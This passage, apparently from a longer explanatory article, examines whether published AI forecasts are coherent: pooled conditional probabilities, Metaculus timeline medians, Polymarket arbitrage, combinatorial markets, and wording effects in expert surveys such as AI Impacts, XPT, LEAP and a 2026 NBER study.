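The second expert is nearly sure that automated research would bring an incident, but gives automated research only a 10% chance. The simple mean of the conditional answers is 60%, and it counts both experts' opinions equally. Averaging the joint probabilities and dividing by the mean probability of automated research instead gives 13.5/40, or about 34%. This weights each conditional answer by the probability that the expert gave to the condition. The result therefore depends on whether the forecasts are averaged before or after conditioning.

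An analyst who has only the published means cannot tell this panel from one whose members gave incoherent forecasts. With the individual answers, the analyst can test each person separately using the linear program from the previous section. The geometric mean of whole distributions avoids both problems, since it preserves independence when every expert treats the events as independent and gives the same answer whether the analyst conditions before or after pooling. However, the result depends on how the analyst divides the future into scenarios.

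### When different people answer different questions

Even the mean forecasts can be incoherent if the respondents change from question to question. Suppose only Ana and Ben give a probability for slow progress, only Ben and Chloe give one for moderate progress, and only Ana and Chloe give one for rapid progress. The means are 45%, 45% and 35%, which sum to 125%.

Random assignment of respondents to questions keeps these conflicts small in a large survey. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and 250 people answer each question, the difference between two means has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Chance could therefore explain why a stronger milestone is rated three points more likely than a weaker one, but a gap of ten points would need another explanation.

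Members of a forecasting platform choose their own questions, so having many forecasters doesn't help in the same way. The people drawn to a question about superintelligence may expect different things from those drawn to a question about a benchmark. Members also update some of their forecasts and forget others, which in effect changes the weights from question to question.

### The Metaculus gap

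Several of these causes may help explain a mismatch between forecasts on three Metaculus questions. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the median date was 14 April 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI and 26 January 2031 for the first general AI, about 57 months later. But the median answer to a separate question about the length of the gap was only 26 months. The post dates from after December 2021, when the gap question opened.

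The wording of the questions is the first thing to check. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets the easier target. According to the criteria quoted in the post, a single system must pass a fairly lenient Turing test (holding a typed conversation well enough to seem human), solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The general AI question requires a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose the machine, the assembly of a model Ferrari, and high scores in academic subjects and programming.

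Another member, casens (2021), asked about the gap in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, but that question measures the time until the first *superintelligent* AI. The post treats this as the same target as general AI, but it is much harder to reach, because the question defines a superintelligent AI as one that can do anything humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, from Nobel-level science to professional sport. The starting point does seem to be the weak AI of the date question.

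This difference in wording makes the puzzle worse. Some humans can pass every test in the general AI question, so a superintelligent AI should be able to as well (unless it does so by delegating to specialised systems, which it may do but a general AI may not). The wait for superintelligence should therefore be at least as long as the wait for general AI. Forecasters who read the three questions carefully should give a median above 57 months, but the actual median was less than half of that.

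A commenter on the post pointed out that medians do not subtract. Suppose three forecasters expect weak and general AI to arrive the following numbers of years from now:

| | Weak AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Second forecaster | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Third forecaster | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| **Median** | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| **Mean** | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The medians for the two dates are five years apart, but the median gap is two years. The mean gap, however, equals the difference between the mean dates (9 − 5 = 4). A single person who considers the three rows equally likely would also coherently report medians of 5 and 10 for the dates and 2 for the gap.

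The median gap can be zero even when the median dates are years apart. Take a forecaster who gives 49% to both systems arriving in year 1, 49% to both arriving in year 11, and 2% to weak AI arriving in year 5 and general AI in year 10. The median dates are years 5 and 10, but the median gap is zero. So coherent people could have produced both the 57 and the 26, though other comments on the post suggest that different people answered the questions or that some let their forecasts go stale. Testing the individual forecasts of members who had answered all three questions would do much to settle whether the forecasters were coherent.

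Metaculus isn't a market, so its members cannot buy one forecast and sell another. A member who notices a contradiction can only add one more forecast to the pool, so the contradiction is not the untaken arbitrage opportunity that one commenter suspected.

The numbers have moved a good deal since the post:

| | Weak AI | General AI | Months between them | Gap question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post | April 2026 | January 2031 | 57 | 26 months |
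| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 33 months |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 | 28 months |

In November 2024, the median answer to casens's question was as high as 42 months. The mismatch was slightly larger in October 2025 than in the post, but by mid-2026 it had shrunk to about ten months. Most of that change came from the forecast date for general AI, which was still September 2032 in March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. By then the criteria had also become a little easier to meet, since the question no longer required a minimum score in every academic subject.

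The remaining ten months are unsurprising because the gap forecasts are heavily skewed toward long waits. In mid-2026, Metaculus showed quartiles of 8.45, 28.1 (the median) and 117 months, which imply a mean of at least 38 months. However, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of general AI and only 357 had forecast the gap, so the two figures still come from different groups of forecasters.

### Coherent distributions with incoherent summaries

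The trouble with medians is part of a more general problem, which *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, September 2026) analyses for forecasts that have to add up, such as regional figures and a national total. Even if the figures add up in every future that a distribution allows, the single numbers that people report from it may not.

One example uses two independent events with a 4% chance each, which could be serious accidents at two AI labs. Each lab has a 96% chance of no accident, so its 95th percentile is zero. But the chance of at least one accident across both labs is 7.84%, so the 95th percentile for the total is one. The labs' 95th percentiles therefore don't add up to the 95th percentile for the total, even though all three come from a coherent distribution.

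Means still satisfy a rule that only adds, subtracts or multiplies by fixed numbers, but they can break a rule that involves a ratio. Hu and Kang consider two equally likely futures, one with 10 unemployed people in a workforce of 100 and the other with 40 in a workforce of 200. The unemployment rate is 10% or 20%, with a mean of 15%, but the mean number of unemployed people divided by the mean workforce is 25/150, or 16.7%. A conditional probability is also a ratio, which is why the two experts' mean of 60% did not match their other means.

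The paper proves that, for percentiles other than the 50th, every linear method of making parts agree with their total can give different answers depending on whether one adjusts the percentiles directly or adjusts the distributions and then reads off the percentiles. For medians, the two answers match if the distributions are normal, because the median then equals the mean, but they can differ otherwise.

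For continuous quantities, percentiles add up at every level only if the parts always rise and fall together. This helps explain why the medians did not add up in the example with the three forecasters, where the one who expected weak AI soonest also expected by far the longest gap. If the forecasters with later dates for weak AI had also expected longer gaps, the medians would have added up exactly. It is easy to imagine a real forecaster who expects weak AI soon and a long gap after it, for example because they regard the weak AI criteria as a few beatable benchmarks that mean little.

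The effect can be large. Hu and Kang tested it on Australian tourism, with forecasts for 76 regions, eight states and the whole country at 28 points in time. The sum of the regions' 95th percentiles typically exceeded the true national 95th percentile by 1.6 times the width of the country's 90% forecast range. The sum is too high because 76 regions are unlikely to all have exceptional quarters at once. AI surveys that ask for the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of being reached can lead to the same mistake. Adding up pessimistic durations for each stage of a project will usually give a completion date that is too pessimistic.

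A publisher could adjust the percentiles so that they add up, but at least one would usually no longer be the correct percentile. It is safer to ask directly about any total or gap that readers will want, and to compute it for each respondent before taking a median.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Trading can remove contradictions between forecasts in a market, but surveys have no such mechanism. If contracts on slow, moderate and rapid progress traded at the panel's medians of 30, 30 and 10 cents, anyone could buy all three for 70 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar. This is the same sure-loss bet as before, and the rest of the market takes the loss. The buying pushes the prices up until they sum to about a dollar. If they sum to more than a dollar, a trader can profit by betting against every outcome.

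In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) looked for prices that guaranteed a profit on Polymarket, a large prediction market where traders buy YES and NO shares in each outcome. They examined 17,218 outcomes in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. For about 41% of these outcomes, a YES share and a NO share together at some point cost noticeably less than the dollar they were certain to pay. Of the 1,578 markets with several competing outcomes, 662 had prices that at some point did not sum to a dollar.

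Some of these opportunities were probably not real. When a share had not traded for a while, the researchers carried its last price forward for up to two and a half hours, and a trader might not have been able to get that price. Traders' actual profits are better evidence. The researchers estimated these at $39.6 million by grouping the trades each account made within about an hour and counting a profit when the combined position was sure to pay more than it cost. This total probably includes some luck, since a trader who bought YES, saw the price jump and then bought NO would also count.

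| Type of contradiction | Profit |
|---|---|
| YES and NO shares in one outcome | about $10.6 million |
| Competing outcomes in one market | about $29 million |
| Linked outcomes in different markets | about $95,000 |

The last row matters most for separate AI forecasts, and its figure is tiny. To find linked markets, Saguillo and colleagues had a language model list the possible combinations of outcomes for pairs of markets on the same topic with the same closing date. Among 46,360 pairs about the 2024 US election, the model marked 1,576 as linked. An automatic check cut these to 374, and a manual check left 13. One typical pair covered which party would win a state and by what margin. None of the 2,267 other pairs they checked met the study's definition.

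Traders had profited from only five of the 13 pairs. The most profitable pair combined the Republicans' margin of victory with control of the presidency, Senate and House, and brought in about $60,000. Most of the other contradictions appeared when few people were trading, and the largest profit available from one was typically around $100.

The $95,000 is a low estimate of what traders earned across markets, and it does not show that linked markets rarely contradict each other. The study counted two markets as linked only if a group of outcomes in one was true exactly when a group in the other was. This rule excluded one-way implications, such as the one between winning the final and winning a semi-final. It would also exclude two nested AI milestones, or the same milestone by 2030 and by 2035, which would have different closing dates as well. The language model may have missed some links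 too, since it got only about four-fifths right in a trial on single markets, where the right answer was known. Even so, the true figure would have to be more than a hundred times larger to match those in the other two rows.

### Why contradictions about distant events can last

Many AI questions will not be settled for years, which makes arbitrage much less attractive. If the three contracts on AI progress cost 70 cents together and pay a dollar next week, a trader makes 43% in a week. If they pay in ten years, the return is about 3.6% a year. A bond paying 4% would return more and would not depend on the exchange still existing. The prices could therefore keep summing to 70% even if no trader is making a financial mistake.

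Totals that are too high can last for the same reason. With all three contracts at 40 cents, betting against every outcome costs $1.80 and is certain to return $2, but over ten years that is only about 1.1% a year. Traders could sell earlier if the total fell back toward $1, but they would be relying on other traders to move the prices. An exchange could reduce the problem by paying interest on the money it holds.

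The calculated profit is also not guaranteed, because a trader usually has to place several orders, and one may go through while another fails. The outcome can be disputed too. Saguillo and colleagues mention a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both winners but the market's rules allowed only one. Questions about general AI leave far more room for dispute. A trader who bets that general AI cannot come before weak AI could lose if the people judging the two questions read the criteria differently.

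### Markets that store a joint distribution

A *combinatorial market* doesn't need arbitrage to keep the prices of its questions consistent. An ordinary market prices each question separately and relies on traders to correct inconsistencies. In a combinatorial market, a computer program stores one joint distribution and calculates every price from it, including prices for conditional bets. The program also takes the other side of every trade, so traders don't have to wait for a partner.

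The economist Robin Hanson proposed the best-known version in the early 2000s. The program keeps count of the tickets it has sold on each combination of outcomes, with each ticket paying $1 if that combination occurs. If it has sold q₁, q₂ and so on, the price of combination i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ / b) / [exp(q₁ / b) + exp(q₂ / b) + …]

The operator chooses b, and a larger b means that moving the prices takes more money. The prices are always positive and sum to one, so they form a joint distribution whatever anybody buys. Buying a ticket on an event means buying one on every combination that includes it.

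Suppose the program starts with the linked distribution from the first section, which gives M 40%, L 30% and I 20%, and b is $100. A trader who thinks an incident is more likely than 20% can raise I to 30% by buying about 54 tickets for $13.35. This also changes the prices of M and L, although the trader has expressed no view on either. M rises to 45%, because the stored distribution gives it an 80% chance if there is an incident and a 30% chance if there is not. L rises to about 34%.

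Suppose the prices are reset to their original values, and a trader agrees with the panel that an incident has a 60% chance if M happens. The market's figure is 40%, so the trader makes a conditional bet that moves it to 60%. The price of M stays at 40%, the chance of both M and I rises to 24%, and the program raises I from 20% to 28%. The panel's contradictory answers cannot occur in this market because the program adjusts the other prices as needed when one changes.

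The operator can lose money, but only up to a limit. If all the combinations start out equally likely, the limit is b times the natural logarithm of their number, or $208 for three events and about $2,700 for 39. Storing every combination is impractical with 39 events, but operators can avoid this by linking each event directly to only a few others. SciCast, a science and technology forecasting site that George Mason University ran in the mid-2010s, used such a network.

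The joint distribution is only as informative as the trading behind it. Until somebody bets on how laws and incidents are related, the market's estimate of that relationship is whatever the operator entered at the start, which is often independence. The operator also has to enter the logical links. If the program doesn't include the rule that AI doing all AI research implies AI doing most of it, it will keep selling bets on the impossible outcome that AI does all of the research but not most of it.

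## What surveys of AI experts show

Many widely quoted forecasts about AI come from surveys, and some of them seem to contradict each other. A few do, because no joint distribution fits them on any reasonable reading of the questions. More often the cause is a *wording effect*, in which people answer nearly the same question differently depending on the wording. Other forecasts are in *tension*, meaning that a joint distribution fits them only if the forecaster holds a surprising belief about how the events are connected.

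### All tasks and all occupations

The best-known mismatch is in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts first ran in 2016. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks but only in 2116 for occupations. Both questions were about feasibility rather than adoption, and both excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

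An occupation seems to be either one complex task or a bundle of tasks. If so, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations cannot be later than the date for tasks. Yet experts' forecasts have put it later in every published survey round. In 2016, the date for tasks was 2061, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put the automation of all occupations 122 years away, in about 2138. In 2022, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

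The 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents either the question about tasks (1,714 people) or the one about occupations (774), so no respondent contradicted themselves. But because the assignment was random, each group's average estimates what all the researchers would have said. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) gives the averages before any curve-fitting. Among respondents who gave probabilities for set dates, the mean was 54.6% for all tasks within 40 years and 24.7% for all occupations within 50 years. The mean for occupations was about 30 points lower despite the ten extra years, whereas chance would typically account for a difference of about two points in groups this large.

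Suppose every researcher had answered both questions, months apart, without comparing them. The answers would then have differed by an average of 30 points in the wrong direction. Each researcher can add at most 100 points to the total difference, and those with their answers in the right order add nothing, so at least 30% would have put the two answers in the wrong order. This calculation does not show which researchers they would be, and researchers who saw the questions side by side might have changed an answer or explained why occupations are harder.

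Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possibilities. One is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, which makes that forecast conditional. This could reconcile the numbers in principle. If machines have a 54.6% chance of mastering every task when nothing disrupts science, the overall chance for occupations can be as low as 24.7% only if the chance of avoiding disruption is at most 24.7/54.6, or about 45%. Researchers would have to think a major disruption more likely than not, which seems too pessimistic to be the main explanation.

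The order of the questions may matter more. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date for all occupations. Respondents may also have imagined more physical work when they read "occupations", or forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

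The gap is best classified as a wording effect. It would be a contradiction if "every task" included everything people do in every occupation, but some of the researchers may not have read it that way.

### Years or probabilities

Another wording effect in the same survey leaves no room for argument about definitions. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until a milestone would be that likely. The other half received three periods and gave the probability that the milestone would happen within each. Everyone kept the same format throughout. Adamczewski reports these median answers:

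| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For all tasks, forecasts reached 50% after 20 years when people gave years and after 40 when they gave probabilities. The pooled curves of Grace and colleagues also differ by a factor of two, with 17 years in one format and 34 in the other.

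Median pooling cannot explain this discrepancy. If half of a group thinks a milestone is at least 50% likely within 20 years, the group's median probability for 20 years is 50%. But the respondents who gave probabilities had a median of 30%. Both formats concern the same event, so the two groups' answers contradict each other, although again no individual gave both.

People may take the numbers in a question as a hint about what a normal answer looks like. Someone who sees periods of 10, 20 and 40 years may hesitate to put 90% on the shortest, while someone asked how many years it will take to reach a 90% chance can write "10". Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. An analyst who finds that one survey's dates are twice as far away as another's should check whether the question formats differ before looking for a disagreement about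 AI.

### One forecast from four groups

Adamczewski combined both questions and both formats into a single forecast for the automation of "all tasks or occupations". It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He did this partly to prevent selective quotation, because he found that others had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations.

The combined forecast also uses medians where the original analysis used means. Adamczewski has very low confidence that this is an improvement, and it makes a large difference. Under the original method, the forecast for occupations does not reach 80% until 2843. Opinion about occupations is polarised, with one cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100% for 2080 and 2100. When the forecasts are combined with a mean, the answers near 0% keep the curve low for centuries.

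Combining the questions into one number is reasonable if they describe the same event, because it averages out some of the wording effect. If they describe different events, the combined number doesn't forecast either one. Either way, combining them hides the mismatch that a coherence check would look for. Adamczewski would rather not reduce the results to one year, partly because individual researchers disagree so much. For 2048, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

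### Extinction

The survey gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, again at random. The most general asked for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another added "within the next 100 years". The third asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome. The 2023 medians were 5% for the first two questions and 10% for the one about loss of control.

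Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the 10% median for extinction through loss of control should not be higher than the 5% median for extinction from AI overall. The conflict is small, and part of it may come from rounding, since people mostly answer such questions with round numbers and a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. However, the 2022 survey produced the same pattern. A likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine, and people often rate a specific story as more probable than a general one that includes it.

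AI Impacts draws a more modest conclusion that holds despite the conflict. Anyone who gives extinction a 5% chance within a century must give it at least 5% overall, and anyone who gives 5% to losing control must give at least 5% to all causes involving AI. The typical researcher's answer in each random group therefore implies at least 5% for the general question, whichever version the group saw.

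A much larger wording effect could undermine even that conclusion. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Its median for human extinction by 2100 was 1 in 15 million, compared with 5% among people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that a researcher who really meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers. The reply makes typing errors an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that researchers would still answer 5% after seeing the examples.

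All these forecasts are now out of date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, though superforecasters and the public were further off. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". This doesn't affect the coherence checks, which compare answers people gave at the same time.

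### General AI without explosive growth

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other over four months. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070.

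Some people think that machines able to replace human workers would make the economy grow that fast, and to them these forecasts look impossible together. Whether they are depends on a conditional probability:

P(growth by 2070) ≥ P(AGI by 2050) × P(growth by 2070 if AGI by 2050)

Here "AGI" means that Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. With 3.8% on the left and 20.5% on the right, the conditional probability can be at most about 19%. For 2100 the limit is much lower. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2.75% to such growth by then and 74.8% to Bostrom affirming AGI, so the conditional probability can be at most 2.75/74.8, or 3.7%. Anyone who gives a higher figure cannot consistently accept both of the other forecasts.

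The tension would become a contradiction under several assumptions. Bostrom would have to wait until AI can cheaply replace human labour before affirming that AGI exists. Such AI would have to raise growth above 15% before the deadline, with no war, law or shortage of another resource preventing it. If all of this were certain, the chance of explosive growth by 2070 would have to be at least 20.5%.

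The superforecasters evidently rejected the assumption about Bostrom. The later survey asked for the probability of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply and fully substitute for human labour or that causes a comparably profound transformation. Their median was 13%, lower than the probability they gave to Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. They seem to have thought that Bostrom would apply an easier standard, or that he might be wrong.

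They also seem to have doubted that replacing human labour would lead to explosive growth, which is a coherent view about economics. Given the 13%, their probability of growth above 15% by 2070, conditional on AI reaching that standard by then, could be at most 29%.

The groups of forecasters also differed, with around 30 superforecasters answering the question about Bostrom and 78 answering the later survey. The medians for the Bostrom question barely change when only people who also took the later survey are counted, so dropouts do not explain the tension. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while the survey was under way, does not explain it either, since it would more likely have raised the later forecasts than lowered them.

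### The same growth by two dates

The post-tournament survey does contain a contradiction, however. It asked for the probability of growth above 15% by 2070 and also by 2100:

| Group | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability in the right-hand column should never be lower. Taking medians cannot explain a lower figure if the same people answered both questions and each answered coherently, and each group had the same number of respondents for both. The 23 AI experts' medians were 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100, so at least 12 of them gave 15% or more for 2070 and at least 12 gave 5% or less for 2100. Since there were only 23 experts, at least one must have done both.

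The wording of the questions probably caused the contradiction. The question about 2070 asked for the probability of "transformative AI" and then defined it as any scenario with growth above 15%. The question about 2100 asked about growth directly. Some respondents may have skimmed the definition and used their own idea of transformative AI. Reading the definition as growth caused by AI would not explain the contradiction, because such growth is less likely than growth from any cause.

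Hadshar points out another mismatch. About 36% of the experts gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but 61% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among superforecasters, the figures were 26% and 38%. The two extra years cannot plausibly explain these gaps. This is another wording effect, because agreeing with a statement is not the same as giving it a probability above 50%. No program could check these answers for coherence without a rule for turning "agree" into a number.

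### A share of votes is not a probability

The summer 2025 first round of LEAP, the institute's regular survey, had a different problem. Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as best matching what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress, although the question was about the share of panelists who would choose each scenario.

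An expected share of votes is a different quantity. Suppose two panelists, Dana and Emil, have these opinions:

| | Dana | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 10% | 30% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is | 80% | 60% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | 15% | 5% |
| **Expected share choosing "rapid"** | 21.5% | 21.5% |

Dana's expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, and Emil's is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%. Both equal 21.5%, so they give the same survey answer even though Emil thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Dana does. The expected share is guaranteed to equal the probability of rapid progress only if the whole panel would recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody would report it otherwise.

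A coherence test such as the linear program would not catch this mistake, because the expected shares for the three scenarios sum to 100%, just as probabilities do. The error appears only when somebody uses the numbers. The median expert in a later LEAP survey gave a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. A reader who takes 23% as the probability of rapid progress would conclude that it adds 2.3 percentage points to the overall risk. If Dana agrees with the 10%, rapid progress adds only one point to her estimate of the overall risk.

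The slow scenario already includes AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that can load a dishwasher. A world with less progress than that would still count as "slow", because the question offers nothing slower. A 28% share for the slow scenario is therefore weak evidence of how many experts expect all the abilities it describes. Critics raised this problem online in November 2025 and also objected that the report left out the words "best matching".

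The institute quickly accepted the point about "best matching", but a staff member defended the rest of the design. He argued that although nobody will be able to settle objectively in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", the institute can count votes, so it can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. He also argued that three scenarios kept the question short, and that other survey questions covered slower and faster progress. A colleague added that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

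In early December 2025, the institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The correction cannot fix answers from panelists who misread the question. One panelist admitted that he had, and others probably did too, since the report had made a similar mistake. The 23% may therefore mix estimates of the share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario with estimates of the scenario's probability.

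A better questionnaire would ask separately for the three quantities in the table: the probability of rapid progress, the share of votes if it happens, and the share if it does not. Researchers could then calculate the expected share from those answers. If the survey also asked for the expected share directly, they could check whether people understood the question by testing whether the two figures are coherent.

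### How LEAP's 2026 timelines fit its other forecasts

In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

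The results, which came out in June, are easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a vote. The survey then asked for dates on the assumption that it happens, and the medians were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances:

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

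As products of medians, these figures are rough, but they put the 50% point in the late 2050s, not in 2050.

The dispute over vote shares affects whether the forecasts in the table look coherent. The 23% is an expected share of votes, so it does not conflict with the 20% probability of AGI by 2039. If it were the probability of rapid progress by 2030, the two would conflict. The institute describes its rapid scenario as one where AI can match or surpass the best humans in both cognitive and physical tasks, which is a higher standard than its definition of AGI, leaving aside cost. The harder achievement would then be more likely despite having nine fewer years. Even that would be weak evidence of incoherence, since the 23% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians.

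In the same LEAP survey, experts also forecast AI's impact on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave AI a 24% chance of reaching Level 9 by 2040, on a par with agriculture, and an 11% chance of reaching Level 10, on a par with the rise of humans. Together, these make a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, compared with about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A person who held both forecasts would have to give a chance of about 15% or more that AI will reach that importance before most of the panel agrees that AGI exists.

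This could plausibly happen if AI transformed most work but fell short in a few professions, or if the panel was slow to agree. If AGI always brought Level 9, the forecasts would still pass, because the 35% chance of Level 9 is higher than the 20% chance of AGI.

The forecasts for METR's time-horizon benchmark are harder to reconcile with each other. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. At the start of the survey, the record for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but did not expect eight hours until 2030. If both forecasts are right, the record will more than double in about eight months and then take three or four years to more than double again.

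This is a tension rather than a contradiction, because a slowdown is possible and the medians of two questions need not lie on one expected path. But a forecaster who expects a slowdown should be able to explain its cause. METR also measured a new record of just over three hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, and some people may have raised their forecast for 2026 without reconsidering the one for 2030. The median superforecaster expected a much smoother path, with 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028.

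All these comparisons use pooled figures, but the Forecasting Research Institute also has the individual answers. For its survey on major risks, it has already divided each respondent's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by the same person's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median ratio was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Any respondent with a ratio above 100% has contradicted themselves, so counting them would show how common the mistake is among experts who answered both questions.

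## Consistency checks inside a 2026 survey on AI and the economy

The contradictions in the last section were found only after the surveys had closed, when nobody could ask the respondents what they meant. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions before analysing their results. They wrote to the experts who gave inconsistent answers, and they published the rules they had used, so others can check those rules.

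### What the survey asked

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. About 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent so that their sample resembled the economists invited. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

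Respondents read descriptions, much like LEAP's, of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and it can manage a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice, which avoids the vote-share problem in LEAP's question.

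Respondents then forecast 15 measures of the US economy, including GDP growth, wealth inequality and the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Each forecast was a median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. For each measure, respondents gave one unconditional median and one for each scenario, for both 2030 and 2050. For five of the measures, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, both unconditionally and assuming rapid progress. In total, these forecasts came to 160 numbers per person.

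Further questions covered six policies: retraining support, more generous unemployment insurance, a universal basic income, a federal "Manhattan Project" for AI, a tax on computing, and a job guarantee. Respondents forecast growth and participation if the US adopted exactly one of these by the end of 2026, and if it adopted none. They answered for 2030 and 2050, both unconditionally and assuming rapid progress.

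The economists' growth forecasts looked like this:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Median annual growth, 2025–2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Median annual growth, 2045–2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The economists' growth forecasts for 2030 fit well with the probabilities they gave to the three AI scenarios. Weighting their forecast for each scenario by its probability gives 2.47%, almost exactly their unconditional forecast. Karger and colleagues see an apparent tension because the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet expected growth to stay close to its recent 2.4%. But the economists did not expect moderate progress to add much growth, and in their written explanations they most often cited the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity.

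### The seven flags

An appendix to the paper lists seven flags that the researchers applied to each person's medians. They also checked that the scenario probabilities summed to 100%, as the laws of probability require. Only some of the seven flags are based on such laws.

| Flag | When it fires | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The unconditional forecast is far from the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities | Law for means, rough guide for medians |
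| 2 | The unconditional forecast is outside the range of the scenario forecasts | Law |
| 3 | The forecasts do not move in one direction from slow to moderate to rapid | Expectation |
| 4 | Faster AI progress has the opposite effect to the one that over 85% of participants expect | Expectation |
| 5 | Faster AI progress has opposite effects in 2030 and 2050 | Expectation |
| 6 | A forecast is outside preset bounds, such as −2% to 30% for growth | Expectation |
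| 7 | Unemployment and three job shares sum to more than 100% | Law for means, rough guide for medians |

In symbols, let q be the unconditional median, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the medians for slow, moderate and rapid progress, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of those scenarios. Flag 1 calculates an implied forecast and fires if it is too far from the stated one:

q̃ = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃

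|q − q̃| > 5 × |q|

The other conditions are:

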